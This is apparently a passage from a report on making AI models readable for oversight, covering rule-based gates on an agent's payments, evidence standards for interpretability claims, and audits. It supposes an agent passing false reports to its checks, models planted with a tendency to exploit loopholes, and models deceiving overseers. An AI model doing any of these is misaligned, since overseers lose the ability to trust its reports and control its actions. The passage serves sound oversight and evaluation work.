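A developer could leave the main model unconstrained and make only a critical component readable. For example, an AI agent that handles a company's invoices could propose payments, which would be approved only if they passed a small set of rules like Rudin's. One rule might require the supplier to be on an approved list, and another might require the amount to match an order.

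This works only if the inputs to the rules are reliable. If the agent itself reports that the supplier is approved, the rules will accept a false report, however readable they are. The rules should take that information directly from the company's records. Such a component could block certain harmful actions even if nobody understands the agent, but it would reveal nothing about the agent's goals. It is also hard to design for open-ended work, such as research or negotiation, where nobody can list the acceptable actions in advance.

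#### Evidence an evaluator could demand

Barez and colleagues propose five standards for claims about a model's internals. An outside evaluator could apply them to a constrained model as follows.

| Standard | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Faithful attribution | A concept's reported contribution matches the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | The readable parts account for a stated share of the behaviour, with a list of the cases they miss |
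| Stability | The findings hold across random starts and rewordings of the input |
| Causal validity | Removing the identified parts stops the behaviour, keeping only those parts preserves it, and other behaviours are unaffected |
| Human interpretability | People understand the explanation and can use it to find faults |

Evaluators should also ask for controls. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against meaningful alternatives. For a model with named concepts, evaluators could train a version on shuffled labels or change randomly chosen concepts, then compare the results. Sengupta and colleagues warn that without such checks, an audit could become "explanation theater", in which a convincing story creates false confidence.

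The evaluator could also use the readable structure to predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input, and record the predictions before anyone runs the model. An overseer most needs to be able to make such predictions, and a plausible but wrong explanation would probably fail this test.

Amodei describes an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Evaluators could adapt this exercise to test oversight directly by planting the same flaw in a constrained model and an ordinary one of similar ability, then comparing how often investigators find it and how long they take.

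The main studies of sparse and concept-based models measured properties such as circuit size and label accuracy, and did not show that imposed structure helps an overseer catch a capable model in a deception. The medical test of Steerling-8B and the grid experiment with gradient routing came closer to a safety task, but they did not show this either, because the medical test did not involve deception and the grid experiment did not involve reading the agent's goals.

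Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early for governments to mandate inspections of models' internals, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred a rule making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Under such a rule, a developer that claimed its model was readable might have to publish the tests behind that claim.
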